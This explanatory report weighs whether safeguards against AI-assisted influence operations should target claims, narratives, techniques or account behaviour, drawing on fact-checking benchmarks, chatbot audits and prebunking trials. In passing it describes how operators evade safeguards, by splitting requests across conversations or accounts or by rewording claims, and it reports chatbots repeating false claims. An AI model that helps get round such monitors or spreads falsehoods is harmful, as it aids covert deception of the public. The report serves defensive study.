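# Should AI misuse safeguards target recurring narratives or individual claims?

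## What a safeguard can look for

An influence operation is a deceptive or covert effort to change what people believe or do, usually by people who hide who they are. Governments, political movements and hired marketing firms ran such operations long before chatbots existed. Operators now use large language models, the systems behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to write posts, invent the people who supposedly wrote them, and translate the text. The companies that build the models forbid this and try to prevent it with safeguards, a loose term for any training, filter or review process that stops or catches misuse. Developers must decide whether a safeguard should look for individual false claims, the recurring stories those claims serve, or something else.

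The developers' own definitions of influence operations focus on deception. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) refers to an intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence, typically while concealing an activity's origin, sponsorship or coordination. Neither definition requires anyone to state a falsehood. The Russian campaign promoted a self-described expert institute with an address in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, many of them real academic work. The deception concerned who appeared to be publishing the articles, and why. By the same reasoning, a person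 who sincerely repeats a false rumour is not running an influence operation.

### Four things to match on

Suppose a user asks a model for 200 short posts, each in the voice of a different resident of one county, saying that election staff burned ballots there on Tuesday. The posts will appear with a real photograph, but it shows staff lawfully destroying blank ballots left over from an earlier election.

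A safeguard could look for a specific claim, meaning a single statement that somebody can check, such as "Election staff burned ballots in this county on Tuesday." Once a fact-checker confirms with the county office that this didn't happen, the developer can add the statement to a list of known falsehoods. Matching against the list is precise, so small changes can evade it. If the user changes the day to Thursday, or has the staff dump voting machines in a river instead, the request contains a new claim that nobody has checked.

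The claim supports a narrative, which is a recurring message that many different claims can support. In this case the narrative is "elections here are rigged", and stories about the Thursday fire, the machines in the river and dead voters all support it. A safeguard that targets narratives looks for the message a text supports, regardless of which incident the text reports.

A manipulation technique is a way of misleading that works on any topic. Scapegoating is one. Another is removing context, which the user with the photograph relies on and which would also work in a post about a hospital or a dam. Text can use these techniques without containing any false statements. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after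 a COVID-19 vaccination, a death that US health officials were investigating. These facts were true, but the headline implied that the vaccine had killed the doctor, which no evidence showed at the time.

A safeguard can also look for behavioural signals, which are evidence from how an account acts, whatever opinion it expresses. The 200 invented residents are such a signal, as is any bulk production of posts for many accounts. These signals would remain if the user switched topic, stuck to the truth, or asked for posts praising the county's elections. But a real resident who wanted help with one post to publish under their own name would not produce them, even if the post had the same claim, narrative and misleading photograph.

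Social media companies faced this choice before AI developers did. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) sorts online deception into manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content; claims, narratives and techniques all fall under content. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines and said it had acted "based on their behavior, not the content they posted". The content included hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in wheelchairs, so Facebook could have based the removal on content but chose not to. The actor's identity matters too, but a developer rarely learns it from a single prompt, and investigators work it out later, if at all.

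"Narrative" is the hardest of these terms to define. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *From Repetition to Recognition* that no universally applicable definition exists. They treat a narrative as a core message and write it down as a superclaim, a general sentence that a reader could agree or disagree with and that is broad enough to cover many separate texts. "Climate solutions won't work" is a superclaim, whereas "climate" is only a topic. In *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels*, Vistak, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) define narratives more broadly, as "recurring ideological structures" that organise claims into worldviews. Here, "narrative" has the simpler meaning of a recurring message that many claims support, and a "superclaim" is the sentence that labels it in a dataset.

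The line between narratives and claims is still fuzzy. Vistak and colleagues use a list of pro-Russian narratives that places "The US is using Ukraine to weaken Europe" under the broader "The West controls Ukraine and uses it for its own purposes". The narrower sentence could be called either a claim or a narrative. A developer who announces a narrative-level safeguard therefore tells people little unless the developer also shows how general its narratives are.

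### Three places to act

A refusal is the model declining all or part of a request. Developers train this behaviour in before release and reinforce it with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. The main advantage of a refusal is that it can come before any of the 200 posts exists. But the model typically has only the current conversation to go on, which doesn't include what the same person asked from another account an hour earlier or where the text will end up. A user who asks for each post in a new conversation looks like one annoyed resident each time.

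A classifier is a separate automated system that labels a prompt or an output as likely to break a rule. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes using versions of Claude as classifiers. Several run at once alongside the main conversation, and each checks for one kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic can steer the answer with added instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. A classifier that checks outputs can catch text that the model should have declined to write. Classifiers also have to use little computing power, since Anthropic's must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

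Monitoring is the review of patterns across many conversations or accounts, usually by classifiers and then human investigators. In one method, hierarchical summarisation, software summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of account-level misuse. Anthropic uses this method for its computer-use tool, and human reviewers examine the users it flags. Investigators also compare spikes in an account's activity with normal use and check their findings against outside reports. Anthropic expects that some harms, including automated influence operations, may look like violations only in aggregate. Operators do spread their work across accounts; one in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts before Anthropic banned them. Monitoring can detect a pattern only after several requests, and by then some of the posts may be public.

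Claims, narratives and techniques appear in the text itself, so a developer can look for them at any point where it can read the text. Some behavioural signals are clear from a single prompt, such as a request for 200 personas, while others are visible only across accounts.

An AI developer also sees a different part of an operation than a social media company does. Anthropic can often observe the planning and writing before anything is public, but once the operation goes live, Anthropic depends on open-source research, data from across the industry and public reporting. The developer mostly has to learn from others whether the 200 residents ever posted and whether anyone believed them.

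### Counting mistakes

A safeguard can miss misuse or interfere with legitimate work. Over-blocking means refusing, flagging or removing legitimate speech. Its usual measure is the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate items that a safeguard wrongly flags. To estimate that rate, a developer needs legitimate requests on the same topics as the misuse. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test that pairs 300 harmful election requests with 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material.

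Precision is the share of flagged items that are real misuse. Unlike the false-positive rate, it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is misuse. The base rate is 50% in a test built like Anthropic's, but far lower in ordinary traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring in language models, uses a figure of roughly 8% for all malicious queries, and influence operations can be only part of that. When misuse is rare, even a good classifier can flag mostly innocent people. If one request in a thousand is misuse, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about ten wrong flags for every right one.

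People make the same two kinds of mistake, and psychologists have studied these mistakes at length. In prebunking, also called inoculation, researchers warn people about misleading content before they meet it, usually with a weakened example and a rebuttal. Van der Linden and colleagues distinguish an issue-based form, which tackles individual false claims or stories, from a technique-based form, which teaches people to recognise tricks such as emotional manipulation and faulty logic. Cross-protection is resistance to kinds of misleading content the prebunking did not cover. Similarly, a developer hopes a narrative-level safeguard will catch claims nobody thought to list.

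A prebunking trial that counts only the falsehoods people reject can give a flattering result. Discernment is the ability to tell misleading content from sound content, and a person with no more of it than before can still reject more falsehoods by distrusting everything more. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates the two. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, apply it to headlines. Let H be the share of true headlines that a person judges true, and FA the share of false headlines that the same person judges true. Then:

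d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. The quantity d′ measures discernment, and c measures bias. A positive c means a tendency to call things false.

A hypothetical reader believes 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. After a training video, the reader believes 60% of true headlines and 20% of false ones. The reader's d′ is about 1.1 both before and after the video, but c rises from −0.29 to +0.29. The reader has become more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. If belief in true headlines had stayed at 80%, d′ would have risen to about 1.7.

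A developer can produce the same illusion by lowering the score at which a classifier flags a post. The classifier then flags more misuse, but also more legitimate posts, and is no better at telling the two apart.

### The case for narratives and the case against

People can use language models to make endless new claims at almost no cost. Fact-checkers have to examine claims one at a time, so, as van der Linden and colleagues observe, people can produce and spread misinformation faster than anyone can check it. But the same narratives recur across many claims. In *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) compare a one-line assertion that no vegetation can exist without carbon dioxide with a long scientific rebuttal arguing that more of the gas has been good for the Amazon's trees. The two texts share almost no words, yet both convey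 the message that carbon dioxide is plant food. A safeguard that used a list of known claims could easily miss one text even if the other were on the list, while a safeguard that matched on the message could catch both. Vistak and colleagues argue that narratives stay stable while wording and platforms change. On this view, a developer who covers a few dozen narratives gains protection against thousands of claims, including some that nobody has made yet.

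Covert operations can use narratives that sincere citizens already believe. People distrust elections or resent their electricity bills for reasons of their own, and an operation can join the argument they are already having. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts, probably run from China, whose operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising costs for ordinary households. Their posts on X appeared alongside links to legitimate news stories. "The debate existed already," OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). A safeguard that matched on this narrative would have treated a parent worried about the power bill the same way as the operators. François raised a related objection to content rules in general, which is that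 lawmakers struggle to define harmful content and human rights law protects much of what they would like to include. On this view, the operators' wrongdoing is faking their identity, and a rule against the narrative would also restrict people who sincerely believe it.

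## How claim-level filtering works and what it misses

A claim-level filter automates the work of a fact-checker. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) divides that work into four stages: detecting claims, matching them against previously checked claims, retrieving evidence, and giving a verdict. An AI developer adds a fifth stage, deciding what to do about the verdict.

### From a post to a verdict

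Suppose one of the 200 posts about the county election reads: "I'm sick of this place. Election staff burned ballots in this county on Tuesday." The filter first has to find the part that somebody could check. Only the second sentence qualifies, since the first expresses a feeling. Finding checkable claims can take background knowledge. Li and colleagues cite a tweet saying that Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now. The sentence looks specific, but Phineas and Ferb are cartoon characters, so there is nothing to check.

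The filter then compares the claim with a store of claims that fact-checkers have already examined. A very simple measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Say the store contains the claim "Election staff burned ballots in this county on Tuesday", marked false, and the developer flags any post that scores 0.7 or more against it.

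| Post | Shared words / all words | Similarity | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election staff burned ballots in our county on Tuesday | 8 / 10 | 0.80 | Yes |
| They torched our votes at the county office two days ago | 1 / 19 | 0.05 | No |
| Election staff dumped voting machines in the river on Thursday | 4 / 15 | 0.27 | No |
| Election staff counted ballots in this county on Thursday | 7 / 11 | 0.64 | No |
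| Election staff never burned ballots in this county on Tuesday | 9 / 10 | 0.90 | Yes |

The filter catches the near-copy. It misses the new story about the river and the paraphrase, which shares only the word "county" with the stored claim. A lower threshold doesn't help much. At 0.25, the filter would catch the river post but also flag the routine notice that staff had counted ballots. The highest-scoring post is from a resident correcting the rumour.

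Modern systems use embeddings instead of counting words. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A good one would probably connect "torched our votes" with "burned ballots". But the river post makes a different allegation, so even a perfect claim matcher should not match it. Two sentences can also be similar in meaning and still disagree. Li and colleagues cite research finding that modern search models rely heavily on similar meaning rather than factual reasoning, so factual distractors and paraphrases can mislead them.

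If nothing in the store matches, the filter can look for evidence in news reports, official records or scientific papers. A second model then reads the evidence and decides whether it supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to judge. The user invented the river story an hour ago, so a search will probably find nothing about it. The developer has to decide how the filter should handle claims with insufficient evidence. Blocking them all would stop eyewitnesses and local reporters from writing about anything new, while allowing them all would let through falsehoods too new for any source to have covered.

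Finally, the developer can have the model decline to write the post, add a correction, or pass the match to a human reviewer. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims, built a version of this into its own chatbot. The chatbot draws on a catalogue of 64,000 examples of false claims and cites NewsGuard's debunking when a user asks about one of them.

### How accurate the stages are

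Systems can detect checkable claims fairly well. The best system that Li and colleagues built was 79.3% accurate at judging whether statements in tweets about COVID-19 were checkable, and 86.5% accurate for statements in political speeches and debates. Guessing "checkable" every time would have scored about 59% and 64%, respectively.

Matching posts to existing fact-checks appears to work even better. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which software searched a large multilingual database for the right fact-check for a social media post. The winning entry put a correct match among its top ten candidates for 96% of posts when the post and the fact-check were in the same language, and for 86% when they could be in different languages. A standard word-matching method scored 81% and 60%.

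These numbers overstate how well a filter would work, though. The organisers collected their posts by following links in published fact-checks, so every post had a match in the database. No system had to conclude that a post matched nothing, which a filter running on ordinary traffic would have to do nearly all the time. A fact-checker can also read through ten candidates, but a filter has to make one yes-or-no decision. And in the original dataset, about 15% of the matches depended on an image or video, as the ballot rumour depends on its photograph.

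Some stored claims are also very broad. One German post in the competition argued that low turnout would invalidate an "occupier statute", and the matching fact-check concerned the claim that Germany is an occupied country. That claim could easily serve as a superclaim. A filter that checks posts against claims this broad already does some narrative matching.

Verification is the weakest stage. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested a range of systems on four sets of claims. The best reached 70.9% accuracy on real-world claims checked against the open web. The same system scored 37.0% on social media claims about climate change, where random guessing scored about 35%. A simple classifier given the claims but no evidence scored 60.2%.

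This last result should worry a developer because the classifier couldn't have known which claims were true, so it must have picked up on wording that happened to correlate with the labels. A filter that works this way would penalise people for how they write. Bad evidence also did harm on the climate claims, where giving a large Llama model search results lowered its accuracy by 19 points. When the researchers supplied the correct evidence instead of search results, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across the four sets. Llama 3.1 is an old model, and the competition systems in the test had to run on modest hardware, so better systems exist. But when the team repeated the evidence test with a closed frontier model, it also did worse with retrieved documents than with the claim alone.

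Speed also matters. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes the system that won that year's main competition for open-web fact-checking. It scored 0.33 out of 1 on a measure that requires both the right evidence and the right verdict. It took 54 seconds per claim, which is acceptable for a fact-checker but too long for a developer to add to every request.

Large chatbots had similar trouble with political claims. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models to predict the ratings given by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Models relying on built-in knowledge scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each rating equal weight, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and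 Policy Center. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so a model is marked wrong even for confusing "False" with "Mostly False". Even so, reasoning and web search did not make the models reliable, while summaries of relevant fact-checks helped.

In both studies, the models did better when they had good evidence. A claim-level filter therefore depends mostly on its store of evidence, and on people having checked the claim in time. More evidence may not settle some claims. *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems struggled most to refute attacks on climate solutions or on climate science itself.

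### Do chatbots repeat known falsehoods?

The best-known recurring audit, NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, tests each chatbot with 30 prompts, three for each of ten false claims circulating online. The "innocent user" prompt is a neutral question about the claim, the "leading prompt" assumes the claim is true, and the "malign actor" prompt is meant to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Analysts record whether each answer debunks the claim, repeats it, or avoids the question. An answer that repeats the claim with only a warning to be careful counts as misinformation.

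In August 2025, NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Euronews (2025) reports rates of 10% for Anthropic's Claude, 17% for Google's Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 46% for the search chatbot Perplexity. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports an average of more than 28% for 11 chatbots.

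The apparent doubling looks less alarming if evasive answers also count as failures. By that measure, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35% over the same year. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots stopped avoiding questions as they gained access to web search, and non-responses fell from 31% to zero. Counting evasion as failure makes sense when a curious reader wants an answer, but not when somebody asks for propaganda, because a misuse safeguard should decline such requests.

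The headline figure combines these cases, so a developer can learn only a limited amount from it about influence operations. A chatbot could do badly because it misinforms curious readers or because it writes falsehoods on request, and those problems need different fixes. The samples are also small. With 30 prompts, one answer moves a chatbot's score by more than three points, and the gap between Claude and Gemini is two answers. The choice of claims also affects the score. According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the failure rate fell from 40% in June to 25% in July, perhaps because July had fewer fast-moving stories and not because the chatbots improved.

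Critics have also objected that NewsGuard's leading and malign prompts provoke the errors the audits find. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that this is deliberate, because real users arrive with assumptions and real propagandists try to get past safeguards. That is a good answer for testing misuse. Others have repeated the audits and got different results, which NewsGuard attributes to new fact-checks and model updates. That is plausible, but such changes also make old results hard to verify. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells data for AI guardrails and now has a competing chatbot.

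NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer test with better results. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 falsehoods spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. They call these "false narratives", but most would count as claims in this report. One was that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the questions to six chatbots with web access, which debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

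NPR graded strictly, so an answer that repeated a falsehood and raised doubts several paragraphs later didn't count as a debunk. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that such questions are rare in normal use. For a developer worried about influence operations, the larger limit is that the test measured how well chatbots protect readers, not whether they would write propaganda. It also covered only English.

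Publishing a fact-check doesn't always stop chatbots from repeating a false claim. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims before and after it wrote about them, and multiple models gave misinformation both times. Errors also go well beyond viral rumours. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) describes an academic audit that rated half of the answers five chatbots gave to medical questions as somewhat or highly problematic. But a high error rate on questions chosen to be difficult does not mean that ordinary users come away misinformed. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine.

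### True stories that mislead

Suppose the matcher recognises every paraphrase and the verifier is always right. If a user asks for 50 posts based on the *Chicago Tribune* story about the vaccinated doctor, the claim-level filter would mark the story as true and let all 50 posts through.

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (*Science*, 2024), Allen, Watts and Rand estimated how much material of this kind mattered on Facebook. They first ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how vaccine headlines changed the intention to get vaccinated. Headlines suggesting that the vaccine was bad for people's health lowered that intention, whether or not they were true. They then used crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021, and combined each prediction with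 the number of people who had seen the link.

Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view but received only 8.7 million views, about 0.3% of all views of vaccine-related links. The *Tribune* story alone received nearly 55 million. The researchers estimated that unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories lowered vaccination intentions by about 2.3 percentage points per American Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged misinformation, a 46-fold difference.

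The estimate depends on several assumptions. The experiments measured whether people said they intended to get vaccinated, not whether they did, and the researchers extrapolated from survey participants reading headlines to about 233 million Facebook users. They counted only links, which leaves out false claims in photos, videos and text posts. Facebook also reduced the reach of stories that fact-checkers flagged, so their low number of views may be partly a result of claim-level moderation. The 46-fold figure suggests that a great deal of influence lay beyond the reach of fact-checking, but it doesn't mean that fact-checking was useless.

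The study also doesn't show what a developer should block. It defines vaccine-sceptical content by its predicted effect on readers, and an accurate report of a death can have that effect without anyone trying to deceive. A safeguard that blocked every true story that might discourage vaccination would block a lot of ordinary journalism.

In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news for promoting potentially misleading narratives*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) searched Twitter for articles from reliable outlets that an unusually large share of fake-news sharers had also posted. They used software to extract short statements of who did what to whom, and looked for statements that recurred in fake news. The co-shared articles contained these recurring narratives more often than other articles from the same outlets. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for people choosing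 articles that suited their party.

One of their examples is a *Washington Post* article with the headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was true, and it is what one would expect when a vaccine works but most people have taken it. If 80% of a population is vaccinated and the vaccine cuts the risk of death by two-thirds, about 27 vaccinated people will die for every 20 unvaccinated people, or 57% of the total. Someone can make the vaccine look useless by posting only the unaltered headline.

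The method finds articles that fit a misleading narrative and appeal to people who share fake news. It doesn't show whether a particular person meant to mislead anyone, or whether readers believed the narrative. The software also matches fairly short statements, so it can flag a careful article that contains them while explaining why the obvious conclusion is wrong. But the study shows why checking the source or the facts of a post may not be enough. Influence operations also use legitimate reporting, as the accounts in the data centre campaign did when they posted links to it.

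### Where claim-level rules work well

Despite these gaps, a claim-level rule has the advantage of being specific. A developer can write down exactly what it blocks, and a user who runs into it can find out which statement caused the problem. If the user thinks the rule is wrong, both sides can look at the same evidence, such as the county office's record of which ballots it destroyed and when. If the record shows that the fact-checker made a mistake, the developer can remove that one entry from the store without changing the rest. An argument about whether a post "supports the narrative that elections are rigged" is harder to settle.

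This also makes the rule easier to defend politically. A developer can refuse to write that ballots burned on Tuesday, whichever party asks, and still help a user argue that the county runs its elections badly. The choice of which claims to check is less neutral. Li and colleagues point out that institutions, regions and cultures differ on which claims are important or harmful enough to check. A store full of one party's falsehoods would be biased even if every entry were correctly identified as false. But outsiders can inspect a list of claims and complain about what is missing.

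Claim-level rules work best on narrow facts with an official answer, such as the date of an election, the location of a polling place or the documents a voter must bring. The developer can store the election office's answer instead of collecting falsehoods. If the stored date is 3 November, any other date contradicts it, including dates nobody has tried yet. The filter still has to recognise that a post is about polling day, and somebody has to update the entry if officials change the arrangements. But the work is worthwhile because a voter who sees the wrong date may lose the chance to vote.

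## Whether prebunking transfers to manipulation people were not trained on

A developer can store a polling date in advance, but not a rebuttal to a rumour that nobody has started. Psychologists who try to protect people from misinformation face the same problem, and many of them now teach people to recognise manipulation techniques instead of rebutting claims. Their trials tested people rather than classifiers, but they show whether learning a general pattern helps with cases that the lesson left out.

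The weakened examples in these lessons are usually silly or harmless. One video teaches people to notice incoherent arguments with a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) gives the main reason to expect transfer, which is that misleading content changes constantly while the techniques behind it largely stay the same. Teaching techniques also doesn't require deciding which political claims are true, and a cartoon example is less likely to make viewers defend their own party.

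The evidence that prebunking transfers to new topics is much stronger than the evidence that it transfers to new manipulation techniques. Suppose a resident of the county watches a video about removing context, which uses a joke about a film review. The next day she recognises the same technique in the photograph of staff burning blank ballots, which is transfer to a new topic. Later she sees a post blaming immigrants for the long queues at polling stations. Recognising this as scapegoating would require transfer to a new technique, because the video covered only removing context.

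### The same technique on a new topic

In the browser game *Bad News*, players build a fake news empire and try to gain followers without losing credibility. They learn six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, polarising groups, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. Roozenbeek and colleagues asked 1,216 players to rate the reliability of nine social media posts from 1 to 7, before and after about 15 minutes of play. Six were real posts that each used one of the techniques, one contained a false claim about the coronavirus, and two were ordinary news from Reuters and the Associated Press.

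The average rating of the seven misleading posts fell from 2.58 to 2.22. Researchers usually report such changes as Cohen's d, which makes different scales comparable:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, and s is a standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The game's effect was d = 0.37, which means that about 64% of the ratings after the game were lower than the average rating before it, compared with 50% if the game had no effect.

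But players also trusted the real news less afterwards. Its average rating fell from 5.35 to 5.18 (d = 0.10), about half as many points as the misleading posts lost. The gap between real and misleading posts widened only from 2.78 to 2.96 (d = 0.10). The change in this gap is the better estimate of how much discernment improved, but it depends on only two real news posts, and trust fell by a statistically significant amount for only one of them. The experiment also had no control group, and players rated the same posts twice, so some of the change could have come from seeing them again.

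Later trials fixed most of these problems. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five 90-second videos about emotional language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In five experiments, they randomly assigned 5,416 Americans to watch one of these videos or a video about freezer burn. Everyone then judged ten posts on topics the videos had not covered, and saw either a manipulative or a neutral version of each post, chosen at random.

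The videos made people better at telling which posts used the technique, with effects from d = 0.28 for scapegoating to d = 0.68 for false dichotomies. When the team repeated the emotional language experiment a year later, the effect was 0.67. Since the posts covered new topics and the scores included neutral posts, this is good evidence that people can recognise a technique they have just learned about in unfamiliar material. The effects were smaller for telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (0.10 to 0.32) and for choosing what to share (0.10 to 0.22), so recognising a technique doesn't always change what people think of the post.

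The same team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, it showed some viewers a single headline and asked which technique the headline used, if any. Across 22,632 answers, people who had seen an advertisement recognised the technique about 5% more often than a matched group who had not. The effect size, measured by Cohen's h, a statistic for comparing proportions, was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the team had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

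Every YouTube headline contained a manipulation technique, so a viewer who had simply become suspicious of everything could also have scored better. Some of the headlines were fairly innocent, and plenty of honest people write that way. One praised what an airline had done for its passengers and said it would make readers tear up, and the correct answer was "emotional language". Another said that people are either part of the solution or part of the problem, and the correct answer was "false dichotomy".

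### A technique nobody taught

Roozenbeek and colleagues ran a second *Bad News* experiment, with about 970 players, to test whether the game helped with false headlines that did not explicitly use any of its six techniques. Players rated the accuracy of four true and four false headlines before the game, and eight different headlines after it. They rated false headlines as slightly less accurate after playing (d = 0.10), while their average rating of true headlines did not change.

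This result is fragile. The researchers randomly chose which of two sets of headlines, A or B, each player saw first. Players who started with set A rated the false headlines lower after the game, but they also rated the true ones lower. Players who started with set B rated the false headlines about the same and the true ones higher. This is probably because the headlines in set A were more believable to begin with. A fairer comparison uses the same headlines, rated by some players before the game and by others after it. In that comparison, the game lowered belief in set A's false headlines (d = 0.20) but not in set B's, so the evidence for transfer comes from only four headlines.

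The experiment also could not show whether a lesson about one technique helps with another, because the game teaches six at once. Roozenbeek and colleagues did not test this with their videos either. The best evidence on this question comes from a much larger European trial.

*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested three videos from a campaign that had reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. The videos covered scapegoating, decontextualisation (removing context) and discrediting (attacking a person instead of their argument). Some of the researchers worked for Google's Jigsaw unit or for Moonshot, the non-profit that had made the videos with Google. About three months after the elections, 19,735 people aged 45 or over watched one of the videos or highlights of Lionel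 Messi's football career. The prebunking videos lasted 50 seconds, though some participants in France, Germany and Italy saw 20-second versions.

Viewers of a prebunking video then judged 16 posts. Eight belonged to the technique they had just learned about and four to each of the other two techniques. Every manipulative post had a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, one post said not to trust an economist on inflation because the economist had been fined for reckless driving, and its counterpart said that economists explain how recessions occur. Participants rated how manipulative each post was from 1 to 7, said whether they would share it, and picked the technique it used from a list that included "None of the above".

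The 50-second videos slightly widened the gap between ratings of manipulative and harmless posts for the technique each video taught, with effects of 0.08 for scapegoating, 0.10 for decontextualisation and 0.12 for discrediting. In the control group, people rated manipulative scapegoating posts 0.63 points higher than harmless ones, and the video added roughly 0.16 points to that gap. Sharing decisions improved by 0.07 to 0.18. Among the 20-second videos, only the discrediting video improved ratings.

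The largest reported effects, 0.20 to 0.38 for the 50-second videos, were for naming the technique, but the scoring makes them hard to interpret. Biddlestone and colleagues subtracted the percentage of harmless posts a person labelled correctly from the percentage of manipulative posts they labelled correctly. Somebody who calls every post scapegoating therefore scores 100 − 0 = 100, while somebody who labels every post correctly scores 100 − 100 = 0. A higher score can mean that people apply the label more freely rather than more accurately.

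Much of the effect seems to come from people labelling more posts as manipulative, whether or not they were. People who watched the 50-second scapegoating video did better on manipulative scapegoating posts (d = 0.36) but worse on harmless ones (d = −0.20). Judging by the reported standard deviations, they labelled about 14 percentage points more of the manipulative posts correctly and about 8 points fewer of the harmless ones. On an even mix of the two, they would get about three more posts right in every hundred, a much smaller improvement than d = 0.38 suggests.

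The supplement to *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports how viewers did on techniques their video had not covered. The table gives the effects of the 50-second videos as Cohen's d. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Video | Posts judged | Gap in ratings | Naming the technique in manipulative posts | Choosing "None of the above" for harmless posts | Naming overall |
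|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scapegoating | Decontextualisation | 0.04 | 0.21* | −0.23* | −0.02 |
| Scapegoating | Discrediting | 0.04 | 0.14* | −0.15* | −0.03 |
| Decontextualisation | Scapegoating | 0.10* | 0.14* | −0.16* | −0.02 |
| Decontextualisation | Discrediting | 0.09* | 0.18* | −0.13* | 0.01 |
| Discrediting | Scapegoating | 0.08* | 0.17* | −0.07* | 0.06* |
| Discrediting | Decontextualisation | 0.02 | 0.16* | −0.16* | −0.01 |

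In all six pairings, viewers correctly named the technique in manipulative posts more often, but they also wrongly found techniques in harmless posts more often. The two changes roughly cancelled out in every pairing except one, where the discrediting video slightly improved performance on scapegoating posts. Viewers who had merely become reluctant to choose "None of the above" would produce much the same pattern, because guessing among the remaining answers would get them more manipulative posts right and more harmless ones wrong.

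The main paper reports that the videos did improve technique discernment for untaught techniques. It probably contradicts the supplement because the two score discernment differently. Subtracting the negative change on harmless posts from the positive change on manipulative ones gives a large positive score. The supplement's overall figures only make sense if its score rewards correct answers on both kinds of post, since a gain of 0.21 and a loss of 0.23 add up to −0.02.

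The ratings are more encouraging. In three of the six pairings, people got better at separating manipulative posts from harmless ones, and in none did they rate the harmless posts as more manipulative. The decontextualisation video helped with scapegoating posts about as much as the scapegoating video did (0.10 against 0.08). This suggests that viewers got slightly better at recognising manipulation in general, not only the technique they were shown.

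These effects are small enough to depend on the method of analysis. In an exploratory analysis in the supplement that allowed for differences between individual posts, ratings improved for all six pairings. But the pairings in which naming improved changed completely. The scapegoating video now helped people name both of the other techniques, and the discrediting video helped with neither. The effects also varied by country. When the team analysed the surveys separately, ratings for the taught techniques improved only in Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland.

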